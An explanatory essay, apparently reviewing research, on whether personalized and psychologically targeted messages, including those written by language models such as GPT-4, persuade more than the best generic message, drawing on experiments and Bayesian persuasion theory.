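# Whether personalization and psychological targeting raise the ceiling on persuasion

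## What personalization is, and what it would mean for it to raise a ceiling

Personalized persuasion means choosing what to say to someone based on information about them. Advertisers, political campaigns and health services all use it, and scholars have long disagreed about how much more persuasive it is than a good message addressed to everyone. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have intensified the disagreement because they can write a new message for each reader at almost no cost.

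*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment that shows personalization in a very simple form. GPT-4, then the most powerful model available to the public, wrote arguments of about 200 words on four political issues, including support for NATO. Some readers got a generic message, for which the prompt simply asked GPT-4 to persuade "a person". Others got a personalized message. For these, the prompt began with facts the reader had just entered in a survey, such as age, occupation, religion and party, and asked for an argument that would persuade someone with those attributes. GPT-4 also had instructions not to let the personalization show. A retired churchgoer and a young nurse might therefore read quite different arguments for the same position. Health researchers call personalization "tailoring".

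Targeting, by contrast, means choosing whom to address. A party that mails one leaflet only to undecided voters is targeting, and a party that mails each voter a different leaflet is personalizing. The word "microtargeting" blurs the two. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* defines it as both selecting people by their data and giving them tailored material, while *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the tailoring alone. The distinction affects what counts as success. Suppose a leaflet moves half the voters by 8 points on an opinion scale and the other half by 2. Mailing it to everyone moves the average recipient 5 points, while mailing it only to the more responsive half moves the average recipient 8. The party has spent its postage better, but no one has moved further than they would have in the larger mailing.

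### What a persuader can know

The information used to personalize messages varies. Debaters in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues received demographic and political facts about their opponents: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Psychological targeting uses traits, motives or values. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Their participants filled in a personality questionnaire, but software can also estimate such traits from Facebook likes, card spending or phone sensors.

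A person's stated beliefs are more directly relevant to the matter in dispute. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 argued with believers in conspiracy theories about the specific theory each one held. Some information becomes available only during the conversation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that a language model can respond to a user's writing style, ask questions and store the answers for later. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) adds physiological signals to the kinds of information that personalization could use.

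Age or gender gives at best a statistical hint about which argument will work, whereas a stated belief can reveal the objection that needs answering. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the iPhone study, objected that the GPT-4 experiment on NATO and other issues had used only "simple sociodemographics", so its failure to find an advantage was to be expected. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, found this puzzling. They answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have those facts on file but seldom have data on personality.

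### Measuring a persuasive effect

To measure how far a message moves people, researchers randomly assign participants either to read the message or to join a control group that reads nothing. Everyone then reports an opinion, often on a scale from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 50 and the readers average 55, the persuasive effect is 5 percentage points. Researchers need the control group because many people already agree with the message. In a propaganda experiment that Noels and colleagues recount, 43.5% of people who read an article by GPT-3 agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of people who had read no article, so the article raised agreement by about 19 percentage points.

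An effect of this kind is an average. A five-point effect could mean that every reader shifted by about five points, or that one in ten shifted by 50 and the rest didn't shift at all.

Many studies ask people how persuasive a message seems, which is easier than measuring whether it persuades them but isn't the same thing. *Sensed but Not Told* treats perceived persuasiveness and movement of opinion as separate outcomes, and cites charity conversations in which changes of style altered trust and empathy without consistently altering donations. Ratings and donations also diverged in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), an experiment that gave 642 Americans a bonus of ten cents each to keep or to share among cancer charities whose social media posts they had just read. Readers rated GPT-4.5's generic posts and its posts for their own demographic group as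 equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 on a seven-point scale. But when human and GPT-4.5 posts were combined, each personalized post drew an average of 13.7% of the bonus and each generic post 11.1%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance for GPT-4.5's posts alone, and personalization made no significant difference to donations in an earlier round of the experiment.

### Four comparisons

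A result for a personalized message is hard to interpret without knowing what the message was compared with. Studies use four baselines: no message, a generic message, a mismatched message (one written for a different kind of person) and a human persuader. In an invented example, a message matched to its reader might move opinion 5 points more than no message, 3 points more than a mismatched message and 1 point more than a human persuader, but no more than a generic message.

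| Matched message (5 points) compared with | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No message (0) | 5 | Whether the message works at all |
| Mismatched message (2) | 3 | The benefit of a good fit plus the harm of a bad one |
| Human persuader (4) | 1 | The writer's skill and the use of data, mixed together |
| Generic message (5) | 0 | The personalization gain |

In three of these comparisons, a researcher could report a success even though personal information added nothing, since the generic message did just as well.

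The confusion is easiest to spot when the comparison group receives no persuasive message. Caffier and colleagues mention a preprint in which personalized conversations with a chatbot raised charitable donations compared with non-personalized conversations on an unrelated topic. This is good evidence that talking to people about charity raises money, but it doesn't show what the personal details contributed, because the comparison group heard no appeal.

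The mismatched baseline is more misleading because it looks like a test of personalization. A message meant for someone else may irritate the reader or seem irrelevant, so the matched message can come out ahead merely by avoiding that harm. In their first study, Matz and colleagues had participants mark their preference on a scale between two advertisements, one written for each end of a personality trait. Extraverts leaned towards the extravert's advertisement. The study included no generic advertisement, so the result is equally compatible with a large gain from personalization and with none.

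Hackenburg and Margetts included both baselines and a control group, so their results show how much the choice of baseline can change the answer. On NATO, the mismatched message moved readers by 0.96 points, the matched message by 5.62 and the generic message by 8.37. Personalization therefore reduced the effect by about a third relative to the generic message, but anyone who had tested only the matched and mismatched versions would have reported a nearly sixfold increase. Across all four issues, the effects were 3.12 points for mismatched, 4.83 for matched and 6.20 for generic, and only the difference between generic and mismatched was statistically reliable. The ratings of GPT-4.5's charity posts are even closer to the pattern in the invented numbers, at 4.93 for matched, 4.94 for generic and 4.55 for mismatched.

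Experimenters also affect how badly a mismatched message performs by choosing how wrong to make it. Caffier and colleagues reversed the whole profile, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man saw posts for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Hackenburg and Margetts drew between one and nine incorrect attributes at random. A wider mismatch can produce a bigger "effect of personalization" even if the personalized message is no better.

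Comparing a personalized model with a human persuader changes two things at once. Salvi and colleagues report that when people debated a GPT-4 that had their personal data, rather than a human who did not, their odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2% higher. Part of that increase may come from the data and part from replacing a person with GPT-4. Their study also had GPT-4 debate without the data, so comparing the two versions of GPT-4 tests personalization separately. That difference was statistically significant, but only narrowly (*p* = 0.04).

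The personalization gain is the persuasive effect of personalized messages minus that of the best generic message. The comparison has to be with the best one because a tailored message can easily outdo a careless general one. Caffier and colleagues guarded against this by giving their writers the same instructions in both conditions, except that the generic condition left out the sentence about the audience. Even so, no experimenter has the best possible generic message, so every reported gain is measured against someone's attempt at one.

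### The ceiling, and why information cannot lower it

The ceiling is the largest persuasive effect that any message or conversation could have on a given audience in a given setting. It depends on the setting because a 200-word text and a ten-minute debate may have different ceilings. It also depends on the audience, since one whose support already averages 90 out of 100 can move up by at most 10 points. A similar limit may explain the results on renewable energy, the fourth issue in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts. Support was extremely high to begin with, and no version of the message, personalized or not, had an effect distinguishable from zero.

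Personalization raises the ceiling if the best a persuader could do with a different message for each person exceeds the best the same persuader could do with one message for everyone. It cannot lower the ceiling, because an ideal persuader can always ignore what it knows about people and send them all the same message. Suppose half of an audience cares mainly about cost and half about safety. A message about cost moves the first half by 6 points and the second by 4, for an average of 5. A message about safety moves them by 3 and 5, for an average of 4. A persuader who cannot tell the halves apart does best by sending everyone the cost message, for an average of 5 points, while one who can tell them apart sends each half the message that suits it and averages 5.5. If the safety message moved the safety-minded half by only 4 points, it would work no better on them than the cost message, and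 personalization would add nothing.

Real persuaders often do worse with more information. On sanctions against China, GPT-4's generic message moved readers by 11.94 points, while its personalized messages moved them by only 7.29. An ideal writer given the same information about readers could have ignored it and still moved them by 11.94 points. The shortfall therefore reflects how GPT-4 used the information. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest one possible explanation, which is that a model that can draw only on a group's typical view may write in stereotypes that put its members off.

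The argument rests on the assumption that merely having information about listeners doesn't affect them. If people learn that a campaign holds a file on them, they may trust even its generic leaflet less, and the campaign can then no longer be as persuasive as it would have been without the file. Voters broadly disapprove of microtargeting, which is one reason GPT-4 was instructed to conceal it.

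Noels and colleagues similarly write that personalization gives a persuader "strictly more degrees of freedom". They conclude that asking whether it can help is less useful than asking how much and by which method, which seems right. They also hypothesize that the negative results in the literature reflect poor technique and that the potential is substantial. The argument from degrees of freedom doesn't support this hypothesis, because it guarantees only a gain of zero or more.

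There are two opposed views on the likely size of the gain. The first is that personal data gives a persuader leverage that mass communication never had. Fears of this leverage spread after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data in the 2016 US presidential election, and language models have revived them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) warns of a "manipulation machine" that would target each person's vulnerabilities without human input. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, Teeny speaks of "the industrialization of influence". *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) calls the benefits of microtargeting "well-established".

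The other view is that people respond too similarly for personalization to matter much. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research finding that a message that persuades one group tends to persuade others by a similar amount. A persuader who has found a strong message would then have little reason to vary it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Few who hold this view claim to have settled the question. In their reply to Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg and Margetts say they expect future experiments to find advantages that theirs did not.

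## How differently people respond to the same message

As the messages about cost and safety illustrated, personalization can add something only if different people respond best to different messages. A formula gives the most that it can add with a given set of messages. If *t* is the effect of one message on one person, in points on the opinion scale, then

gain = (average over people of each person's largest *t*) − (largest average *t* of any single message)

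In an invented example, an audience is half renters and half homeowners, and a persuader has two messages in favour of a housing plan. Message A moves the renters by 6 points and the homeowners by 2, and message B does the reverse. Sending either message to everyone moves the audience by an average of 4 points. Sending A to the renters and B to the homeowners moves both groups by 6, a gain of 2 points.

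If A instead moves renters by 8 and homeowners by 2, while B moves them by 5 and 1, the two groups differ even more in how they respond to A. Renters are the easier audience, but A is the best message for both groups. A persuader who knows exactly who rents and who owns will still send A to everyone, so there is no gain from tailoring the message.

People can therefore differ in how persuadable they are without needing different messages. Knowing who is persuadable can still help a campaign a lot. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the canvassing organisation Working America ran field experiments early in a campaign, found pockets of persuadable voters and used the results to decide whom to canvass. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, past experience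 and intuition. Canvassers could get all of that benefit while using the same script at every door.

Each effect can be split into three parts: how strong the message is in general, how persuadable the person is in general, and a deviation specific to that person and message. Personalization can produce a gain only if the deviations are large enough to change which message works best for some people. In the second housing example, the deviations are half a point each, too small to overturn A's average lead of 2 points.

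### Choosing with an imperfect user model

The formula assumes a persuader who knows every effect in advance. Real persuaders have to predict. Suppose there are *K* messages, all equally good on average, and each person's deviation for each message is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The user model's predictions correlate *r* with the true deviations, where 0 is blind guessing and 1 is perfect knowledge. If the persuader always sends the message with the highest prediction, the gain is about

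*r* × *s* × *e*(*K*)

where *e*(*K*) is the expected value of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. The reasoning takes two steps. The highest of *K* predictions stands, on average, *e*(*K*) standard deviations above the typical prediction, so with a perfect user model the chosen message would beat the average by *s* × *e*(*K*) points. With an imperfect one, some of what made that prediction the highest was error, and the true advantage shrinks by the factor *r*. No generic message does better than the average, because the messages were assumed to be equally good, so the whole advantage counts as gain.

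With *s* set at 2 points, the gains come out as follows.

| Messages to choose from | *e*(*K*) | Gain if *r* = 0.1 | Gain if *r* = 0.3 | Gain if *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 6.5 |

Going from 8 messages to 1,000 multiplies the gain by only 2.3, so the ability to write endless variants helps a machine less than one might expect. Doubling *r* or *s* doubles the gain. Because the gain depends on the product of *r* and *s*, we can't work out either one from the gain alone. A set of large experiments with chatbots found a gain of 0.43 points. With eight messages, a gain of that size fits *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.3 just as well as *s* = 3 and *r* = 0.1.

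The assumptions mostly make personalization look more effective than it is. Messages for the same position tend to share arguments, so someone who responds unusually well to one will probably respond well to similar ones. If the deviations for different messages correlate at 0.75, the gain halves. The figure for 1,000 messages also depends on the far tail of the distribution, where a normal curve may fit poorly and a user model has few examples to learn from.

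The estimated gain from personalization is largest when the messages are equally effective on average. For two such messages, with *s* = 2 and *r* = 0.3, the gain is 0.34 points. If one message is a point better on average, the gain falls to about 0.05, because the prediction is seldom strong enough to justify choosing the other one. Personalization therefore offers much less to a campaign that has already tested its messages and found a clear winner.

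Evidence on *r* is indirect. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 debates from a defunct website with a description of a voter on the site, and asked which side that voter agreed with after reading the debate. GPT-4, now an old model, was right 44% of the time and paid crowdworkers 40%, while random guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. The task is easier in one respect than a persuader's, because a person's opinion after a debate depends heavily on their opinion before it. A persuader has to predict which of two messages would move that person further.

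### Fifty-nine experiments on presidential advertisements

To estimate *s* directly, a researcher would have to see how the same person responds to two messages from the same starting point. That is impossible because the first message changes the person before they see the second. Experimenters instead compare averages between groups, and they find variation only along the characteristics they measured.

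Groups are also hard to compare across separate studies, because the studies differ in their samples, questions and timing as well as their messages. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck avoided this problem in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) by repeating one experiment through most of an election year. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to watch either presidential campaign advertisements or, as a control, a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote. By election day, the researchers had tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments.

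The average advertisement moved ratings of its target candidate by 0.05 of a point in the intended direction, equivalent to a little over 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. These small averages could have concealed large effects that cancelled out or appeared only under certain conditions, so the study compared Democrats, Republicans and independents; battleground and safe states; attacks and promotions; and advertisements from candidates and from outside groups. None of these comparisons showed a large difference.

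Some individual weeks showed much larger effects. One experiment in early May found an effect of nearly half a point in the wrong direction, and one in October found more than half a point in the right direction. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, theorists would have had a handful of large, contradictory findings, which they would probably have attributed to the content of the advertisements or the kind of voter who saw them. Across the full set, the spread between experiments was no greater than expected from random sampling (*p* = 0.09 for ratings and 0.07 for votes).

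These results support the thesis that different groups move in parallel, that is, that people who start far apart shift in the same direction and by similar amounts when they see the same message. If groups moved exactly in parallel, *s* would be zero and personalization would add nothing. It would also add nothing if groups moved by quite different amounts but all responded best to the same message.

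The one departure from parallelism in the data is that Democrats responded differently to the two sides' advertisements. They moved by 0.106 of a point in response to advertisements that favoured their own side and by −0.026 in response to advertisements that favoured the Republicans. Republicans showed no such pattern, moving by 0.039 and 0.048. A Democratic campaign can't use this difference to match messages to people, because it has no use for a Republican advertisement, however well it might suit some voters. The campaign needs to know whether different advertisements for its own candidate work best on different people, and comparing the two sides' advertisements can't settle that.

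The estimates of variation are also less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. When Coppock and colleagues broke the results down by party and state, a formal test rejected the idea that all groups responded the same way in candidate ratings (*p* = 0.0002), but not in votes (*p* = 0.96). They estimated the standard deviation of the true effects on ratings at 0.15 of a point, which is small on a five-point scale, as they stress, but three times the average effect of 0.05. If a persuader could use all of that variation, which is a far too generous assumption, choosing perfectly between two advertisements that are equally effective on average would add 0.08 of a point to the average effect. So the experiments rule out enormous effects from a single advertisement much more firmly than they rule out a personalization gain that is large relative to the effect of a generic advertisement.

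The researchers had spent their budget on many short surveys, so they also did not measure the characteristics that psychological targeting relies on, such as personality, moral values and how much people enjoy thinking things through. The evidence supports little more than their conclusion that expensive efforts to tailor advertisements "require careful consideration".

### Letting a model choose the advertisement

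Differences between groups measure the gain from personalization only indirectly. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured it directly in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They built a system that personalized advertising, which they call targeting, by choosing an advertisement for each person, and compared it with showing everyone the single best advertisement.

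MIT News' *Study* describes research done in two phases. The first involved more than 23,000 people and covered two policies, universal basic income and an immigration bill called the US Citizenship Act of 2021. Some participants got only basic information about a policy, while the others each watched one of many video advertisements about it. The researchers used the results to find which video worked best overall and to train a machine learning model to predict which would work best on people with particular characteristics.

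The second phase compared the strategies on over 5,000 people. One group saw the video that had performed best overall, another saw a video picked at random, and a third saw the video the model had picked for each of them. A control group again got only the basic information. The model used one to four facts about each person.

The second phase tests the choices on new people because picking the best-performing messages from noisy data exaggerates how good they are. Even if two videos work equally well on everybody, one may look better among Democrats and the other among Republicans in any finite sample, purely by luck. Applying the gain formula to those same numbers would then show a gain that doesn't exist.

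Choosing which video to show each person based on a single characteristic could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single video. The 70% is relative, so if the best single video moves people by 2 points, targeting would add another 1.4 points.

The advantage also varied substantially between the two policies, according to MIT News. *Political micro-targeting*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that on immigration the personalized choice was more than twice as persuasive as the single best message. Two policies are too few to establish why the advantage varied, but an immigration bill may offer more arguments that appeal to one party and repel the other.

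Adding more facts about each person brought no further benefit. David Rand, a co-author, said they had got "just as much persuasive advantage" from one attribute as from several. A natural explanation is that party, ideology and moral values go together in American politics, so once a model includes one of them, the rest add little information and *r* barely rises.

Having too few people in each group could produce the same result. Suppose 10,000 people are divided among 20 videos, so that 500 see each one. Splitting those 500 by party into three groups leaves about 167 people per group. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, each group's average has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Splitting each group again by sex and three age bands leaves only about 28 people, and the standard error rises to 5.7 points, which is larger than most of the effects the model is meant to distinguish.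 Statistical models can reduce the problem by pooling information across groups, but they can't eliminate it. So the result doesn't show whether the finer differences between people are absent or just too small to detect in a sample of this size.

Rand raises a related practical obstacle, which is that political campaigns rarely learn whether an advertisement changed anyone's mind. A company that sells goods on Facebook finds out who bought them and can keep improving its choices. The experiment drew on 23,000 measured responses, and most campaigns have nothing comparable.

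Tappin and colleagues also tested a campaign in which the model could choose which issue to raise with each person as well as which video to show. According to Gilbert + Tobin, who quote the paper, personalization did slightly worse in this campaign than showing everyone a single pretested advertisement on the same issue. It still clearly beat sending out untested advertisements. One possible reason it lost its advantage over a good generic message is that the best advertisement was well ahead of the others on average, which is when personalization adds least under the formula.

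In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) used a model to allocate advertisements against Joe Biden during the 2020 election. Among respondents who were unaligned and had not yet voted, this raised the share opposed to Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share intending to vote for him by 7.1, compared with allocating advertisements at random. These effects are large for political advertising, but they may overstate the benefit of targeting. Random allocation includes weak advertisements, which a campaign could drop for everybody without knowing anything about individual voters. The figures also describe one subgroup, which makes them less certain than an average over the whole sample.

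### Better generic messages, and small groups that averages can hide

Campaigns' own tests now provide much more evidence about how advertisements differ. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the whole archive, so selective publication can't have distorted the results.

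Their findings, as the teaching site PoliSciData summarizes them, concern the generic message more than the personalized one. Common theories of advertising are limited in how well they predict which advertisements will persuade, and how well they do depends on the context, so campaigns that can afford to test advertisements and then run the winners widely gain an advantage. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suspects that campaigners waste much of this potential because they can't discount their own reactions when they judge what will work on people unlike them. Testing can correct that mistake without personal data about the eventual audience. It also makes a gain from personalization harder to achieve, because the personalized message has to beat a better generic one.

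Most reviews find that personalization brings a small gain. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) concludes that microtargeted messages are rarely more effective than the single most persuasive message for the whole population. *Nano-targeting or mass appeal?* (LSE Impact Blog, 2025) reports that climate messages fitted to individuals were not uniquely persuasive either, even though climate policy should suit personalization, since different groups prefer different measures and no single package suits everyone.

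A more fundamental objection is that studies of average effects can miss effects on small groups. Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, describes research on undisclosed advertisements that discouraged voting in the 2016 US election and were aimed heavily at particular demographic groups. People who saw the ads were less likely to vote than people who did not. The study itself, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, attributes earlier null findings on Russian interference partly to this use of averages.

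The objection is arithmetically sound. A message that moves 2% of the audience by 10 points and nobody else raises the average by 0.2 of a point. Even with 34,000 participants, Coppock and colleagues would not have detected this effect unless they had known which 2% to look at. The study is weaker as evidence of a large effect, because advertisers, not researchers, decided whom to reach, and they may have picked people who were already less likely to vote. Aggarwal (2023), reporting on an experiment with a large digital campaign, concluded that such campaigns probably have only modest differential effects on turnout in presidential elections. Even a large effect on a small group wouldn't show that the group needed a different message from everyone else.

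## What a persuader gains in theory from knowing the audience's beliefs

Experiments can only compare messages already written, but economists have a model of persuasion in which one can calculate the best message a persuader could send, and therefore what it is worth to know the listener. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced it in *Bayesian Persuasion*. A sender wants a receiver to take some action, and can influence the receiver only through evidence, not payments or threats. Before learning the facts, the sender commits to a rule for producing and revealing evidence, such as running a test and publishing the result. The receiver knows the rule, sees the evidence, updates by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence) and then does whatever seems best.

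### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example has a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both start by believing the probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if her belief reaches 0.5. With no evidence, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor commissions an investigation that always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants.

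The prosecutor can get twice as many convictions with a less accurate investigation. Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty. Suppose the investigation reports "guilty" for all 300 and also for 300 of the 700 innocent defendants. A judge who sees a "guilty" report knows that such reports are right half the time, so she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. A report of "innocent" is always right, so she acquits. She therefore convicts 600 defendants, although she knows that only 300 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

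No investigation can do better, because the judge's beliefs must average back to the belief she started with. Here she believes 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, which averages to 0.3. A report of guilt can make her more confident only if its absence would have made her less confident, and for someone who updates correctly the two movements cancel out on average. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, and no belief can be lower than 0. If she convicts in a share *q* of cases, her average belief is therefore at least 0.5 × *q*. Since that average has to be 0.3, *q* can't exceed 0.6. For any starting belief below the judge's threshold,

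highest conviction rate = starting belief ÷ threshold

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that correct updating imposes no other restriction. Every spread of beliefs with the right average has a rule that produces it, so the prosecutor can reach this ceiling.

The persuader gains only because the judge's verdict changes abruptly at a belief of 0.5. If he only wanted to raise the judge's average belief, he would gain nothing from any rule. Experiments in which a message raises average opinion don't contradict this, because the theorem averages over all the ways the facts might have turned out, while participants read about the facts as they are, and often only the facts that help the persuader.

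### What it is worth to know the judge

Suppose half the judges convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and the stricter half require at least 0.75. The ceiling for a strict judge is 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4. To reach it, the prosecutor needs an investigation that reports "guilty" for all 300 guilty defendants but only 100 of the innocent ones, so that a "guilty" report is right three times out of four. The table shows how often each kind of judge convicts.

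| Investigation | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose one for everyone | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Tight one for everyone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Loose for lenient judges, tight for strict ones | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A prosecutor who can't tell the judges apart does best with the tight investigation, which gets convictions in 40% of cases. One who can tell them apart gets convictions in 50%, so knowing the judge raises the conviction rate by 10 percentage points. The gain formula for a fixed set of messages gives the same figure, but we also need to rule out a better investigation, perhaps one with three or more possible reports.

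Kamenica and Gentzkow's method does this with a graph of the average conviction rate against the judges' belief. The rate is 0 below 0.5, one half between 0.5 and 0.75, and 1 from 0.75 upwards. The next step is to draw the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that stays on or above the graph. Its height at the starting belief is the highest average conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve with one rule. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.75, so at 0.3 its height is 0.4.

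Knowing which judge is sitting doesn't help the prosecutor if all the judges are alike. In this example, the gain peaks at about 13 points, when two-thirds of the judges are lenient. Even perfect knowledge leaves the conviction rate far below 100%, because it lets the prosecutor reach each judge's ceiling but not exceed it.

Imperfect knowledge of an audience's beliefs can be useless to a persuader. Suppose a user model labels each judge lenient or strict and gets 60% of the labels right. If the prosecutor uses the loose investigation on judges labelled lenient, he wins a conviction in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of those cases, compared with 40% for the tight one, so he should ignore the labels. The labels help only when more than two-thirds of them are right. At 80% accuracy the overall conviction rate reaches 44%, and at 90% it reaches 47%. A test of personalization with the 60% model would therefore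 find no benefit, even though a sufficiently accurate model would bring one.

### Asking the receiver

Asking the judges whether they are lenient or strict wouldn't help a prosecutor who has no data on them, because a lenient judge would do better to claim to be strict. She reaches the right verdict 90% of the time with the tight investigation but only 70% with the loose one, which is exactly as often as if she acquitted everyone. The prosecutor ends up using the tight investigation on everyone and gets his 40% again.

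Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) prove a general version of this in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*. In their model, a receiver decides whether to act, and only the receiver knows what they would give up by acting. A sender who also knew this would tailor the evidence to it. But if the sender has to ask, a single rule for what evidence to show everyone can achieve anything that tailoring the evidence to the answers could.

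Kolotilin and colleagues describe limits to this result in a supplement to the paper. If the receiver has three or more options, a sender who offers a menu of investigations can sometimes do better than with any single one. The same can happen with two options if there are at least three possible states of the world and the receiver's benefit isn't linear in the state. People deciding how strongly to support a policy have more than two options, so asking may help real persuaders somewhat. The theorem also assumes that receivers know what the sender will do with their answers. People who type their religion and party into a survey before reading a message by GPT-4 probably don't know this, so they have no reason to disguise their answers.

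Receivers may also know something about the facts. *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) considers a shopping platform that promotes a product to a customer. The product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the customer will buy only if she expects it to be at least 0.75. If she has no information of her own, the platform should reveal only whether the quality is above 0.5. Products above 0.5 have an average quality of 0.75, so she buys half the time, twice as often as she would if she knew the exact quality.

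If customers have private hints about a product's quality, the platform does best with two selling messages. The first, used for products with quality around 0.75, persuades every customer. The second, used for a mix of the very best products and some fairly poor ones, persuades only customers whose hints were encouraging. The platform would gain nothing by asking customers about their hints and tailoring its messages to their answers. A single public message can therefore achieve some of what personalization does, because people with different knowledge draw different conclusions from it.

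Guo, Li and Shi (2019) reach a similar conclusion about sellers in *Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure*. Under their assumptions, giving different information to different kinds of buyer can't bring in more revenue than giving everyone the same information, unless the seller can also vary the price. Kolotilin (2018) shows in *Optimal information disclosure* that expected payoffs need not consistently rise or fall as the receiver's private information becomes more precise.

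### Receivers who start from different beliefs

The prosecutor and the judge agree about the probability of guilt before the investigation. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a sender and receiver who openly disagree. In the paper's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, which will bring his agency a benefit of 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. He is enthusiastic and gives the three values probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. The politician gives them 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects only 1.1.

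If the politician ran a pilot study that revealed the true benefit, she would expect the bureaucrat's effort to fall to 1.1 on average. She does better with a study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he knows the benefit is either 1 or 2, considers 2 far more likely, and raises his effort to 1.83. The politician is 90% sure that the benefit isn't 1.5, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat is only 60% sure of that, so he expects the average to stay at 1.7.

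Each person still expects their own beliefs, on average, to end up where they started. The politician expects to gain because she and the bureaucrat disagree about which result is likely. Whether his effort really rises depends on which of them is closer to the truth. Alonso and Câmara prove that, when there are at least three possible states and the receiver acts on an expected value, the sender can expect to gain in this way for almost every pair of starting beliefs. They also prove that disagreement does not give the sender "more ways" to move beliefs than agreement does.

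The politician can exploit the disagreement only if she knows what the bureaucrat believes. If he had been a sceptic who expected less than 1.1, she would have gained by revealing everything, but revealing everything to an enthusiast would leave her worse off. This is a theoretical reason to expect personalizing by stated beliefs to persuade more than personalizing by age or gender.

### Separate messages to several people

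Kamenica and Gentzkow's method extends easily to many receivers if each cares only about their own action and the sender's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each receiver. The sender can then treat each receiver as a separate problem, as the prosecutor did with the lenient and strict judges. Arieli and Babichenko studied a group whose members have different thresholds for accepting a proposal. In their model, as Guo and Shmaya note, everyone knows everyone's threshold, so the sender has nothing to find out.

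Private messages can also help a persuader for a reason unrelated to knowing each person's beliefs. Suppose three jurors decide by majority. Each initially believes there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and votes to convict if that chance reaches 50%. If they all hear the same report, the conviction rate can't exceed 60%. The prosecutor can do better by reporting to each juror separately. Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty, and he tells all three jurors "guilty" for each of them. For 450 of the 700 innocent defendants, he tells two jurors "guilty" and varies which two. Each juror then hears "guilty" for 300 guilty defendants and 300 innocent ones, which is just enough to make the juror willing to convict, so the majority convicts 750 of the 1,000 defendants.

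The jurors are identical, so the extra 15 points come from privacy, not from fitting the message better to each juror. The gain also depends on jurors who neither compare messages nor think strategically. When the defendant is guilty the vote is unanimous, so a single juror's vote can change the verdict only when the defendant is innocent, and a juror who realized this would acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their method doesn't extend easily to receivers who care about each other's actions. An experiment that measures opinions one reader at a time would miss this benefit of private messages.

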